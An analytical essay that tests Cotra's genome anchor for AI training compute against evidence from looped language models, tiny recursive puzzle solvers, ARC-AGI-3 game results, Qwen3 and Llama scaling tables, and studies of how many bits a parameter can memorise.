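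A genome holds instructions for growing a brain, and experience then adjusts the brain's connections to store what the person learns. A language model's parameters hold everything the model has learned from its training text, so they are more like the synapses of an adult brain. A brain has at least 12,000 times as many synapses as Llama 3 8B has parameters. Llama's closest equivalent to a genome is the code Meta's engineers wrote to set the network's design, random starting values and training procedure.

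This difference explains why the anchor has 13 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second, compared with about 10 for Llama 3 8B. A genome-like code would unfold into a brain-sized network, and running that network for one subjective second would use every connection the code describes.

On this view, Meta's training run for Llama 3 8B resembles one brain learning over one lifetime, while the genome anchor estimates the compute needed to improve the recipe for a brain, which takes a great many lifetimes. Each data point in the anchor requires running a network for five and a half years at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total. That is more than twice the compute used to train Llama 3 8B, and the anchor's median implies 1.8 billion such data points.

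Scott Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten that searching for a short program that outputs a brain would be very different from current machine learning. Developers would have to let each candidate program unfold before they could evaluate it, and they probably don't have the time that evolution had. The unfolding itself might take little compute. Even at 300 operations per connection, writing out 3 × 10^14 connection strengths would take about 10^17 FLOP, the same as running the finished network for ten subjective seconds. Most of the compute would go to running the network for long enough to evaluate the program that produced it.

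### Why Cotra doubted that researchers could build one

Cotra estimated that ordinary networks perform about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. Image networks can go higher because they apply the same small set of parameters at every position in a picture. She accepted that far higher ratios were possible in principle, and gave the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that had some learned parameters for judging positions but that people generally consider a conventional program.

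That example is close to her first reason for doubt. Designers of an ordinary network don't need to understand much about how a brain works, because training can adjust almost everything. Cutting the number of parameters a millionfold leaves far more of the network's behaviour to the fixed design, which the researchers have to get right themselves. She regarded this as a large step from machine learning towards ordinary programming.

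She also thought that if such networks were easy to build, researchers would already have been using them for language, games and images, because fewer parameters would need less data and therefore much less compute. Since researchers weren't using them, she inferred that they would have to work out how the genome directs brain development and imitate it, or invent something equally effective without that knowledge.

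Her remaining doubt was that, even with a suitable design, stochastic gradient descent might not find good values for the parameters. The path to a good network might be less direct, training might have to continue for much longer, or gradients might not be usable at all. In any of these cases, the data requirement would probably grow faster with the number of parameters than her formula assumes.

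Epoch AI observed in 2022 that machine learning architectures still did not look much like the human genome. Researchers have since built several networks that reuse a small set of parameters many times, and these allow a partial test of her doubts.

### Language models that loop

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter language model that runs part of its network in a loop. Two layers read the text, a block of four layers processes the result repeatedly, and two more layers predict the next token. The number of loops varied at random during training and averaged 32, which gives the eight layers an effective depth of 132.

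About 1.5 billion of Huginn's parameters are in the looped block. With 32 loops, the model performs about 140 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. This is 14 times as much as Llama 3 8B and about 94,000 times less than the genome anchor assumes. To reach 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, Huginn would have to loop about 670,000 times per token.

Looping increased the compute needed for training. Geiping and colleagues put it close to that of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. For the 795 billion tokens they used, that is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times what an ordinary model with 3.5 billion parameters would need. Training compute therefore depends heavily on how often a network reuses its parameters, which supports the view that Llama's low training compute is weak evidence about how much a genome-like network would need.

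The loops clearly improved Huginn's maths. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it solved none with one loop and 35% with 32. The loops helped much less with recalling facts. On MMLU, the general knowledge test, Huginn scored 24% with one loop and 31% with 32, when guessing would give 25%.

Huginn compares less favorably with an ordinary model that took similar compute. OLMo 2 7B, which has twice as many parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens, took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule. It scored 62% on GSM8K and 61% on MMLU. Some of the difference in scores comes from the data, because Geiping and colleagues used a largely untested mixture and could do only one full run.

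The Huginn paper suggests that a looped model has less room to memorise facts but more capacity to reason about the information it is given, as one might also expect of a genome-like network. In one science test, Huginn's score rose by 11 points when each question came with a relevant fact. However, the ordinary Pythia models gained between 7 and 13 points, so this test doesn't show that looping was responsible.

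Their difficulties in training bear on Cotra's doubt about the search. In the first large run, the model's internal states for different tokens became almost identical and learning stalled. In the second, the model learned to ignore the loop, and it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one. The third run succeeded after they changed how the layers rescale their outputs and lowered the learning rate. Problems of this kind had not appeared in their small tests.

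Running a looped model also takes extra computation and memory. *LoopCoder-v2*, a 2026 paper on looped models for programming, points out that each loop is another full pass through the block, and that standard software stores intermediate results for every layer in every loop. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could keep the results of only four loops without doing worse on a conversation benchmark, so the extra memory may be avoidable, although each loop still adds computation.

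### How much a loop is worth

The genome anchor gets its low data requirement from its small parameter count, even though the network does as much computation as one with 400,000 times as many parameters. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, provide a way to check whether this is realistic. They trained 116 small language models, all with an effective depth of 20 layers. Some had 20 separate layers, while others got part of their depth by running a smaller block two, four or eight times. They then fitted DeepMind's equation to the results, replacing the number of parameters with an effective number:

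effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

Here N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N_rec is the number in the loop, and r is the number of loops. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if φ were 0, the extra loops would be useless. The measured value of φ was 0.46, so a block run four times is worth about 1.9 different blocks, and a block run eight times is worth about 2.6. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

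At equal training compute, the looped models predicted text worse than the ordinary ones, and the disadvantage grew with the number of loops. The disadvantage at four loops was similar in a larger run with about 20 times the compute. These results support Cotra's suspicion that if reusing parameters were an easy way to save compute, people would already be doing it.

Extending the formula to the genome anchor is a huge extrapolation, but it gives a rough idea of how much looping could matter. A network of 750 million parameters that looped 400,000 times would do as much computation as an ordinary network with 300 trillion parameters, but it would predict text only about as well as an ordinary network with 280 billion, roughly a thousandth as many.

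The data requirement also changes, because for a fixed number of loops the compute-optimal amount of data depends on the effective number of parameters, just as it depends on the actual number in an ordinary network. The effective number here is about 380 times the anchor's 750 million, which with Cotra's exponent of 0.8 requires about 115 times as much data. Her median would rise from 3 × 10^33 to about 3.5 × 10^35 FLOP. This is between the original figure, where data scales with the actual parameter count, and the 10^38 FLOP that results if data scales with computation.

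The result depends heavily on φ, which varies with how the network is designed and trained. When Schwethelm and colleagues adjusted the parameters using only the last few loops, a common way to save compute, φ fell to 0.38. Adding parallel paths for information between loops raised it to 0.65, which would give the genome-sized network an effective size of about 3 trillion parameters. All these measurements used eight loops or fewer and tested only text prediction. Schwethelm and colleagues also cite comparisons at equal compute in which looped models caught up with or overtook ordinary ones on reasoning benchmarks.

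### Tiny networks for puzzles

The networks with the most computation per parameter in this comparison are specialist puzzle solvers. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced one of them, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters in two layers. TRM stores a draft answer and a set of working notes as internal numbers. In each improvement step, it goes through a cycle three times, updating the notes six times and then revising the answer once. It takes up to 16 steps, so it can pass through the same two layers 336 times before giving its final answer.

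TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Most large language models at the time scored lower on both. TRM also solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on about 1,000 examples. A version with four layers instead of two, and twice as many parameters, solved 80%. With so little data, fewer parameters seem to have helped, which fits the genome anchor's premise that a compact network needs fewer examples.

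Later work casts doubt on how much the repetition contributes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a public version of TRM that scores about 40%. The model reached 38% after the first round of recursion. Much of its score came from solving 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and taking a majority vote. With a single attempt per puzzle, it scored 29%.

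They also found that the model scored zero if they replaced the label that identifies each puzzle. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues explain the label's role in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026). Developers train these models on the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not on the final answers. When the model runs, it has only the label in place of those examples, and the label points to a set of numbers learned for that puzzle. TRM therefore learns each puzzle's rule during training rather than as it runs, and a truly new puzzle would need more training. The genome anchor, by contrast, needs a compact network that can learn new things quickly by itself.

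The benefit of recursion varies a lot between tasks. Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained several of these models and an ordinary network under similar conditions:

| Task | Ordinary network | TRM | Their own 13.6-million-parameter recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku | 18% | 87% | 98% |
| Mazes | 8% | 80% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 34% | 45% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, two attempts | 2% | 3% | 12% |

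Recursion made the most difference on Sudoku and mazes, where the solver can improve an answer by applying the same rules repeatedly. Making the recursive model larger did not consistently help. Running it for more steps than in training helped mainly with Sudoku and arithmetic.

In the arithmetic task, the researchers compared two ways of choosing which six of the repeated passes to learn from. One gave 71% accuracy on answers outside the range seen in training, and the other gave 18%. So gradients work for networks like these, but small choices in how to use them again had large effects, much as Cotra feared.

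The table below compares computation per parameter. For the puzzle solvers, each grid square counts as one token, and five tokens count as one subjective second. This is a rough convention, since a person takes in a whole grid at a glance.

| Network | Parameters | Passes through the reused part | FLOP per parameter per subjective second | How many times higher the genome anchor is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
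| Llama 3 8B | 8.0 billion | 1 per token | 10 | 1.3 million |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 per token | 140 | 94,000 |
| Recursive model of Shakhvalieva and colleagues, on ARC-AGI-1 | 13.6 million | 96 per answer | 960 | 14,000 |
| TRM | 7 million | 336 per answer | 3,400 | 4,000 |
| Genome anchor | 750 million | not specified | 13 million | 1 |

Voting over 1,000 versions of a puzzle would bring TRM's figure to a few million, within a factor of ten of the anchor's. But the attempts don't build on each other, so they are a poor substitute for one long computation. Each attempt also takes only about 4 × 10^12 FLOP, enough for Llama 3 8B to write about 265 tokens.

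Nobody is known to have trained a network with both the size and the computation of the genome anchor, even on short tasks. The compute required no longer rules it out alone. With a horizon of 32 subjective seconds, Cotra's formula gives about 6 × 10^26 FLOP for such a run, close to what xAI used for Grok 4. But a company would have to use that much compute on a design that has so far been worse than ordinary networks at predicting text.

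### Whether reasoning tokens change the ratio

Many language models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they do more computation per answer with the same parameters. Whether this raises the ratio depends on what counts as a second of experience. Each reasoning token takes the usual 2 FLOP per parameter, so if the model's own tokens count as experience, at five per second, the ratio stays at 10.

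The ratio goes up if we instead measure time by how long a person would take over the same problem. If a person needs a minute and the model writes 30,000 tokens, that is 500 tokens for each second of the person's time. This works out to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, the top of the range Cotra expected for ordinary networks. Matching the genome anchor's ratio would take 6.7 million tokens per second, or 400 million for the one-minute problem.

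The two kinds of extra computation also work differently. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that make the sequence longer from those that make the network effectively deeper, and describes the gains from extra loops as unreliable. Geiping and colleagues consider it wasteful to reduce each step of a model's reasoning to a single word. A loop instead passes on the model's full internal state, which in Huginn is 5,280 numbers per token.

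Long chains of reasoning probably matter more for the anchor's horizon than for its computation per parameter. Cotra suggested several ways around a long horizon. One was to train a model to reproduce the result of a long chain of short steps, which she compared to how DeepMind trained its Go program, AlphaGo Zero. This method could replace some learning from years-long episodes, using a network with an ordinary amount of computation per parameter.

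### If the network is an ordinary one

All of this concerns a compact network. In Cotra's preferred interpretation, the model is an ordinary network with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and the genome only indicates how many long-horizon examples it needs. It would then not matter whether researchers can make a small network perform as well as a large one.

This removes one objection to the estimate, but it doesn't make Llama 3 8B a better comparison. On this interpretation, 750 million is a guide to the number of multi-year examples, not the size of any network, and its resemblance to the parameter count of a small language model is a coincidence of units. The network Cotra was estimating training compute for is nearly 40,000 times the size of Llama 3 8B.

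The genome still has a large effect on the estimate. Cotra describes a more general view in which a substantial share of the training data, perhaps 1% or 10%, has to involve long horizons. The medium-horizon anchor implies about 10^14 data points for a network of this size. If 1% of them lasted five and a half years, training would take 1.7 × 10^36 FLOP. Limiting the long data points to 1.8 billion, as the genome anchor's median implies, lowers this more than 500-fold.

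Only the short-horizon part of such a training run is comparable to Meta's run. That part would take about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, or 1% of the total, but this is still about 40 million times the compute of Llama 3 8B. The larger network accounts for a factor of about 42,000, and the rest comes from about 1,000 times as much experience. The other 99% of the compute would go to examples that last for years, which Meta and Alibaba did not use in pre-training. To test this interpretation, developers would have to train ordinary networks of several sizes partly on very long examples, and see whether the number of long examples needed stayed roughly constant as the networks grew.

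## The reading that small models count against the genome hypothesis

Cotra's preferred interpretation is that the size of the genome limits how many long examples a good learner needs. If so, training a model that learns new skills about as well as a small animal should have taken little compute. Nobody had such a model in 2020, and Cotra counted this against the genome anchor. Companies have since trained many models at about the scale she had in mind.

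### The mouse calculation

Mice have about as many base pairs as people, so a mouse genome also takes up about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Cotra combined this number with her example of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She again assumed 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, a tenth of her figure for a mouse's brain, and an hour-long horizon. With one data point per byte of genome, training takes:

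10^11 FLOP per subjective second × 3,600 subjective seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 data points = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Cotra estimated that, under the genome anchor, it would cost $2.25 million to train a model that could learn a complex new skill, such as a game, over several subjective minutes. Her rate of 10^17 FLOP per dollar actually gives $2.7 million. Either sum was affordable in 2020, since OpenAI had already used slightly more compute on GPT-3. But despite various attempts, researchers had not produced such a model. Cotra called this failure "substantial evidence against" the anchor. She did not count it against her neural network anchors, because she estimated that the same ability would cost $200 million in an ordinary network, and nobody had much reason to spend that much on a model that learns games.

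However, her $200 million price assumes about 22 data points per parameter, which follows from setting K to 1,700, while her $2.25 million price assumes one. The table uses the same assumptions for both networks, including the K of about 140 that her genome anchor's median implies.

| Data points | Genome-sized, 7.5 × 10^8 parameters | Ordinary network, 3 × 10^9 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One per parameter | 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, $2.7 million | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, $11 million |
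| K = 140 | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, $6 million | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, $19 million |
| K = 1,700 | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, $77 million | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, $230 million |

A genome-sized network saves only a factor of three or four in each row, because an ordinary network on this scale has only four times as many parameters as a mouse has bytes of genome. The saving becomes huge only at human scale, where the ordinary network has 400,000 times as many. The lack of game-learning models in 2020 is therefore only weak evidence about the genome anchor in particular. If K is high, both networks were too expensive for anyone to bother training. If K is low, a company could have afforded either one, so their absence counts against the ordinary network almost as much as against the genome-sized one.

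### How closely Llama 3 8B matches the calculation

Meta's small model resembles Cotra's imagined learner in almost everything except its parameter count and the kind of experience it had.

| Quantity | Cotra's mouse calculation | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.5 × 10^8 | 8.0 × 10^9 |
| FLOP to run for one subjective second | 10^11 | 8 × 10^10 |
| Subjective seconds of training | 2.7 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^12 |
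| Length of one example | 1 hour | 27 minutes, counting each training sequence as one |
| Number of examples | 7.5 × 10^8 | 1.8 × 10^9 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.7 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |

Llama's total is higher mainly because it includes the backward pass, which Cotra's formula leaves out.

She offered two explanations for the limited success of meta-learning: the models were too small, or their horizons were too short. Llama 3 8B has more parameters than the 3 × 10^9 she thought a game learner might need, and only slightly less computation. If it can't learn a new game in an hour, its size is not an obvious reason by her estimates.

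### Learning an unfamiliar game

The closest thing to Cotra's example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and aren't told the goal, so they have to explore, work out how the game behaves and decide what to aim for. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is close to the ability Cotra thought a transformative model would need.

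The score measures how few actions a model takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players. A model's score on a level is

(human actions ÷ model actions)^2

up to a maximum of 1, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1%. Reasoning between actions is free. The foundation's earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), treats this as a way to compare how efficiently people and AI systems learn. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while the best of the leading models scored 0.37% at the release.

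Scores rose quickly after that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry its own notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If Astra had been equally efficient on every level, this score would mean it took about a quarter more actions than the human baseline.

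Models that learn new games within a session now exist, so Cotra's argument from their absence no longer holds. But they don't support the mouse calculation, because companies appear to have trained them with far more compute than it allows. Grok 4's training compute was about 1,900 times the 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP in that calculation and about 20 times Cotra's estimate for an ordinary network. Its successor, Grok-4.20, still scored 0.00% in March, so large amounts of compute were evidently not enough by themselves.

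A model's score also depends on how much it can remember during the game. OpenAI found that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. Sol had the same parameters in both tests, so a low score does not always mean that a network lacks the ability.

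Most published results are for the largest companies' best models. An 8-billion-parameter language model would probably score close to zero, since much more capable models did in March. Software written for a particular game wouldn't settle the question either. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with hand-built software and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, reports that StochasticGoose scored 12.58% for action efficiency on an early preview of the games, the highest of any AI system. StochasticGoose is not a language model. It combines reinforcement learning with a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition. The survey also describes systems that do all their task-specific learning on the puzzle they are solving and can outperform pretrained models. Such systems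 learn by adjusting their parameters, though, whereas Cotra's test concerns a network that has its own, faster way of learning.

### What small language models can learn from their context

A language model can also learn from the text it is given, without any change to its parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains several results relevant to how well small models do this, but none involves learning through trial and error.

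Nexus tests whether a model can use software functions from descriptions of them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 38.5% on it, the 70-billion-parameter model 56.7% and the 405-billion-parameter model 58.7%. When a long text had several facts planted in it, the small model found 98.8% of them, against 98.1% for the largest. But it was much worse at answering multiple-choice questions about very long texts, scoring 65.1% against 83.4%. The small model seems able to remember a long session but less able to use the information.

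Meta also gave partly or fully trained models a little extra training on two sets of maths problems. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on the harder MATH test, but the largest model's gains were negligible. Meta's researchers suggested that the largest model's reasoning and in-context learning were strong enough that it didn't need specific practice. The largest model may also have had less room to improve on GSM8K, where its finished version scores 96.8%.

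The original Llama 3 8B is also limited by its context window, which holds only 27 minutes of reading, so an hour-long lesson would not fit. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B can hold about 128,000 tokens, or seven hours of reading.

### Models of different sizes trained on the same text

Families of models provide a more direct test of whether parameter count limits ability. Meta trained its three Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens each, so their scores show how performance changes with size when the amount of training text is nearly constant.

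| Test | What it measures | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge and reasoning | 48.3% | 66.4% | 73.3% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 32.8% | 46.7% | 51.1% |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 84.5% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| MATH | Competition maths | 51.9% | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 72.6% | 80.5% | 89.0% |

These scores are for the finished chat models. Meta used the largest model to improve the smaller ones after pre-training, so the table may understate the effect of size.

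Alibaba's Qwen3 series includes smaller models, one of them close to the genome anchor's 750 million parameters. The scores below are for the base models, before post-training or distillation. The last column shows the base version of Llama 3 8B, which Alibaba tested in the same way.

| Test | Qwen3 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 52.8 | 62.6 | 73.0 | 76.9 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 66.6 |
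| MMLU-Pro | 24.7 | 36.8 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 65.5 | 35.4 |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 41.5 | 54.5 | 72.6 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 87.4 | 57.7 |
| GSM8K | 59.6 | 75.4 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 92.5 | 93.4 | 55.3 |
| MATH | 32.4 | 43.5 | 54.1 | 60.8 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 20.5 |
| EvalPlus, programming | 36.2 | 52.7 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 44.1 |
| CRUX-O, predicting a program's output | 27.0 | 36.4 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 36.8 |

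Below 8 billion parameters, scores on every test rise steeply with size. Each doubling between 0.6 billion and 8 billion adds roughly eight points on MMLU-Pro, MATH and EvalPlus. Above 8 billion, the gains shrink to about four points per doubling on MMLU-Pro, two on EvalPlus and almost nothing on MATH. On GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, the smallest model scores 26.8% and the 32-billion-parameter model 49.5%.

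Independent tests of the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on show a similar pattern. *BeDiscovER* (2025) tests models on how parts of a text relate to each other. On one English set, the scores are 22.6 at 0.6 billion parameters, 38.7 at 8 billion, 43.1 at 14 billion and 43.2 at 32 billion. Scores on two other sets also level off after 14 billion.

The comparison depends on Alibaba having trained every model size on the same number of tokens. An early commentary, Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025), questioned whether the smallest models had trained on the full amount. Alibaba's technical report, published soon afterwards, says they did. If they trained on less, some of the apparent effect of size would be due to the difference in data.

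### Separating parameters from computation

These results show that a small ordinary network is worse than a large one, but the genome anchor does not quite deny that. In an ordinary network, computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters. Qwen3 0.6B uses about 6 × 10^9 FLOP per subjective second, and even Qwen3 32B uses only about 3 × 10^11. The anchor assumes 10^16 FLOP per subjective second with only 750 million parameters.

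Alibaba's mixture-of-experts models partly separate parameter count from computation per token. These models have many alternative blocks of parameters and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token, so it does less computation per token than Qwen3 4B.

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B-A3B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
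| Total parameters (billions) | 4 | 30 | 14 | 32 | 235 |
| Parameters used per token (billions) | 4 | 3 | 14 | 32 | 22 |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.6 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 65.5 | 68.2 |
| BBH | 72.6 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| MATH | 54.1 | 59.0 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 71.8 |
| CRUX-O | 55.0 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 79.0 |

Extra parameters help even without extra computation. The 30B-A3B model beats the 4-billion-parameter model on all four tests and roughly matches the 14-billion-parameter model, which does nearly five times as much computation. The 235-billion-parameter model beats Qwen3 32B with about two thirds of its computation.

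The looped language models in the previous section offer the opposite comparison: they use more computation on the same parameters, and the benefit was small for the compute it took. Together, the two comparisons are the best evidence for this reading. With the training methods that companies use now, extra computation is a poor substitute for parameters. However, the evidence covers only text prediction and models with a few loops, and the anchor's ratio of computation to parameters is thousands of times higher than in either comparison.

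### Whether small models spend their parameters on facts

A defender of the genome anchor can reply that a language model, unlike a genome, has to store facts such as the capital of Peru. If most of a small model's parameters hold such facts, its low scores are weak evidence of how many parameters a good learner needs.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a parameter can store by training language models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so anything a model gets right must be memorised. The amount memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. With ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached their capacity and then began to generalise.

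Other methods give lower figures. In experiments on invented facts, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when the models saw each fact 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fitted a line to the results of 96 training runs on examples with random labels and got 0.78 bits per parameter. The table compares these figures with the genome's 6 billion bits.

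| Source | Bits per parameter | Capacity of Llama 3 8B (billion bits) | Parameters needed to store the genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 6.3 | 7.6 billion |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 16 | 3.0 billion |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 29 | 1.7 billion |

By this measure, Llama 3 8B can store at least as much information as the genome contains, while a network with 750 million parameters could store only 10% to 45% of it. This conversion is better than Cotra's one parameter per byte, though it still ignores how much of the genome concerns the brain. Using 1.7 to 7.6 billion parameters in her formula would raise the anchor's median only two- to sixfold.

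The same measurements show that facts could fill a small model. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that English Wikipedia and textbooks contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, and a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. Nobody has measured what share of Llama 3 8B's parameters store facts.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better training can fit a skill such as following instructions into fewer parameters, because the skill is a general procedure, but can't do the same for arbitrary facts. If a university could have been founded in any of 500 years, recording the right year takes about 9 bits, no matter how good the training is.

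Li tested this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, such as when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Release date made almost no difference. Other research has found that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, which would have raised the scores by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li measured a rise of 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

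Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which probably strengthened the link with size. This should have less effect on the finding about release dates, which matters more here.

Alibaba's table provides a separate check. Qwen3 0.6B came out about a year after Llama 3 8B and has a thirteenth of its parameters, but it scores higher on both maths tests, with 32.4 against 20.5 on MATH and 59.6 against 55.3 on GSM8K. It scores lower on MMLU, which depends more on facts, with 52.8 against 66.6. The maths comparison favours Qwen because Alibaba used much more synthetic maths and code. Better training data gave a much smaller model more mathematical skill but did not make up for the missing knowledge.

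The facts reply is therefore partly right, because small models have room for more skill than their 2024 versions had, and a developer could build one that looks facts up instead of storing them. But facts don't fully explain the advantage of size. Predicting a program's output requires few facts, yet CRUX-O scores rise by ten points between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and by twelve between Qwen3 4B and the mixture-of-experts model that does less computation. Extra parameters seem to hold skills as well as facts, even in the best current small models.

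### The hour-long episodes that nobody provided

The other reply is that Llama 3 8B had as much experience as the model in Cotra's mouse calculation, but the wrong kind. Her calculation assumes 750 million hour-long episodes in which the model has to learn something new and training rewards it for learning well. A language model can predict most tokens well without learning anything new from the document.

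Long documents may give some practice in learning. A model predicting the end of a technical manual has to use what the beginning explained. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a final stage of pre-training on sequences of 32,768 tokens, which take 1.8 hours to read, after earlier stages on sequences that take 14 minutes. Three quarters of the text in the final stage came in pieces that take between 55 minutes and 1.8 hours to read. If the stage used 300 billion tokens, it had about 9 million sequences, or 1% of the number in Cotra's calculation, and few of them would have taught a new skill.

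The proper test would not need much compute. At five tokens per subjective second, an hour-long episode is 18,000 tokens, so 750 million episodes come to 13.5 trillion. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on them would take about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than Meta used for Llama 3 8B. It would cost more money, though, because the model would have to write its own actions one token at a time, which uses chips less efficiently than reading.

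Finding enough different things to learn would be harder. The full ARC-AGI-3 set has somewhat over 1,000 levels. A developer who used one level per episode would have to repeat each about 750,000 times, and the model could memorise the games instead of learning how to learn them. Cotra suggested that many copies of a model could compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, where the other players would keep producing new situations. In a small example she gave from OpenAI, teams of agents playing hide-and-seek developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

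Developers could run this test with networks of several sizes, all on the same episodes. If the smallest network learned new games nearly as quickly as the largest, the larger models' advantage in the Llama and Qwen tables would probably come from storing knowledge. If the smallest didn't keep up, that would be much better evidence against a compact learner than any result from models trained mainly on text. Even a success would cover only an hour-long horizon, while the anchor's is five and a half years, nearly 50,000 times longer.
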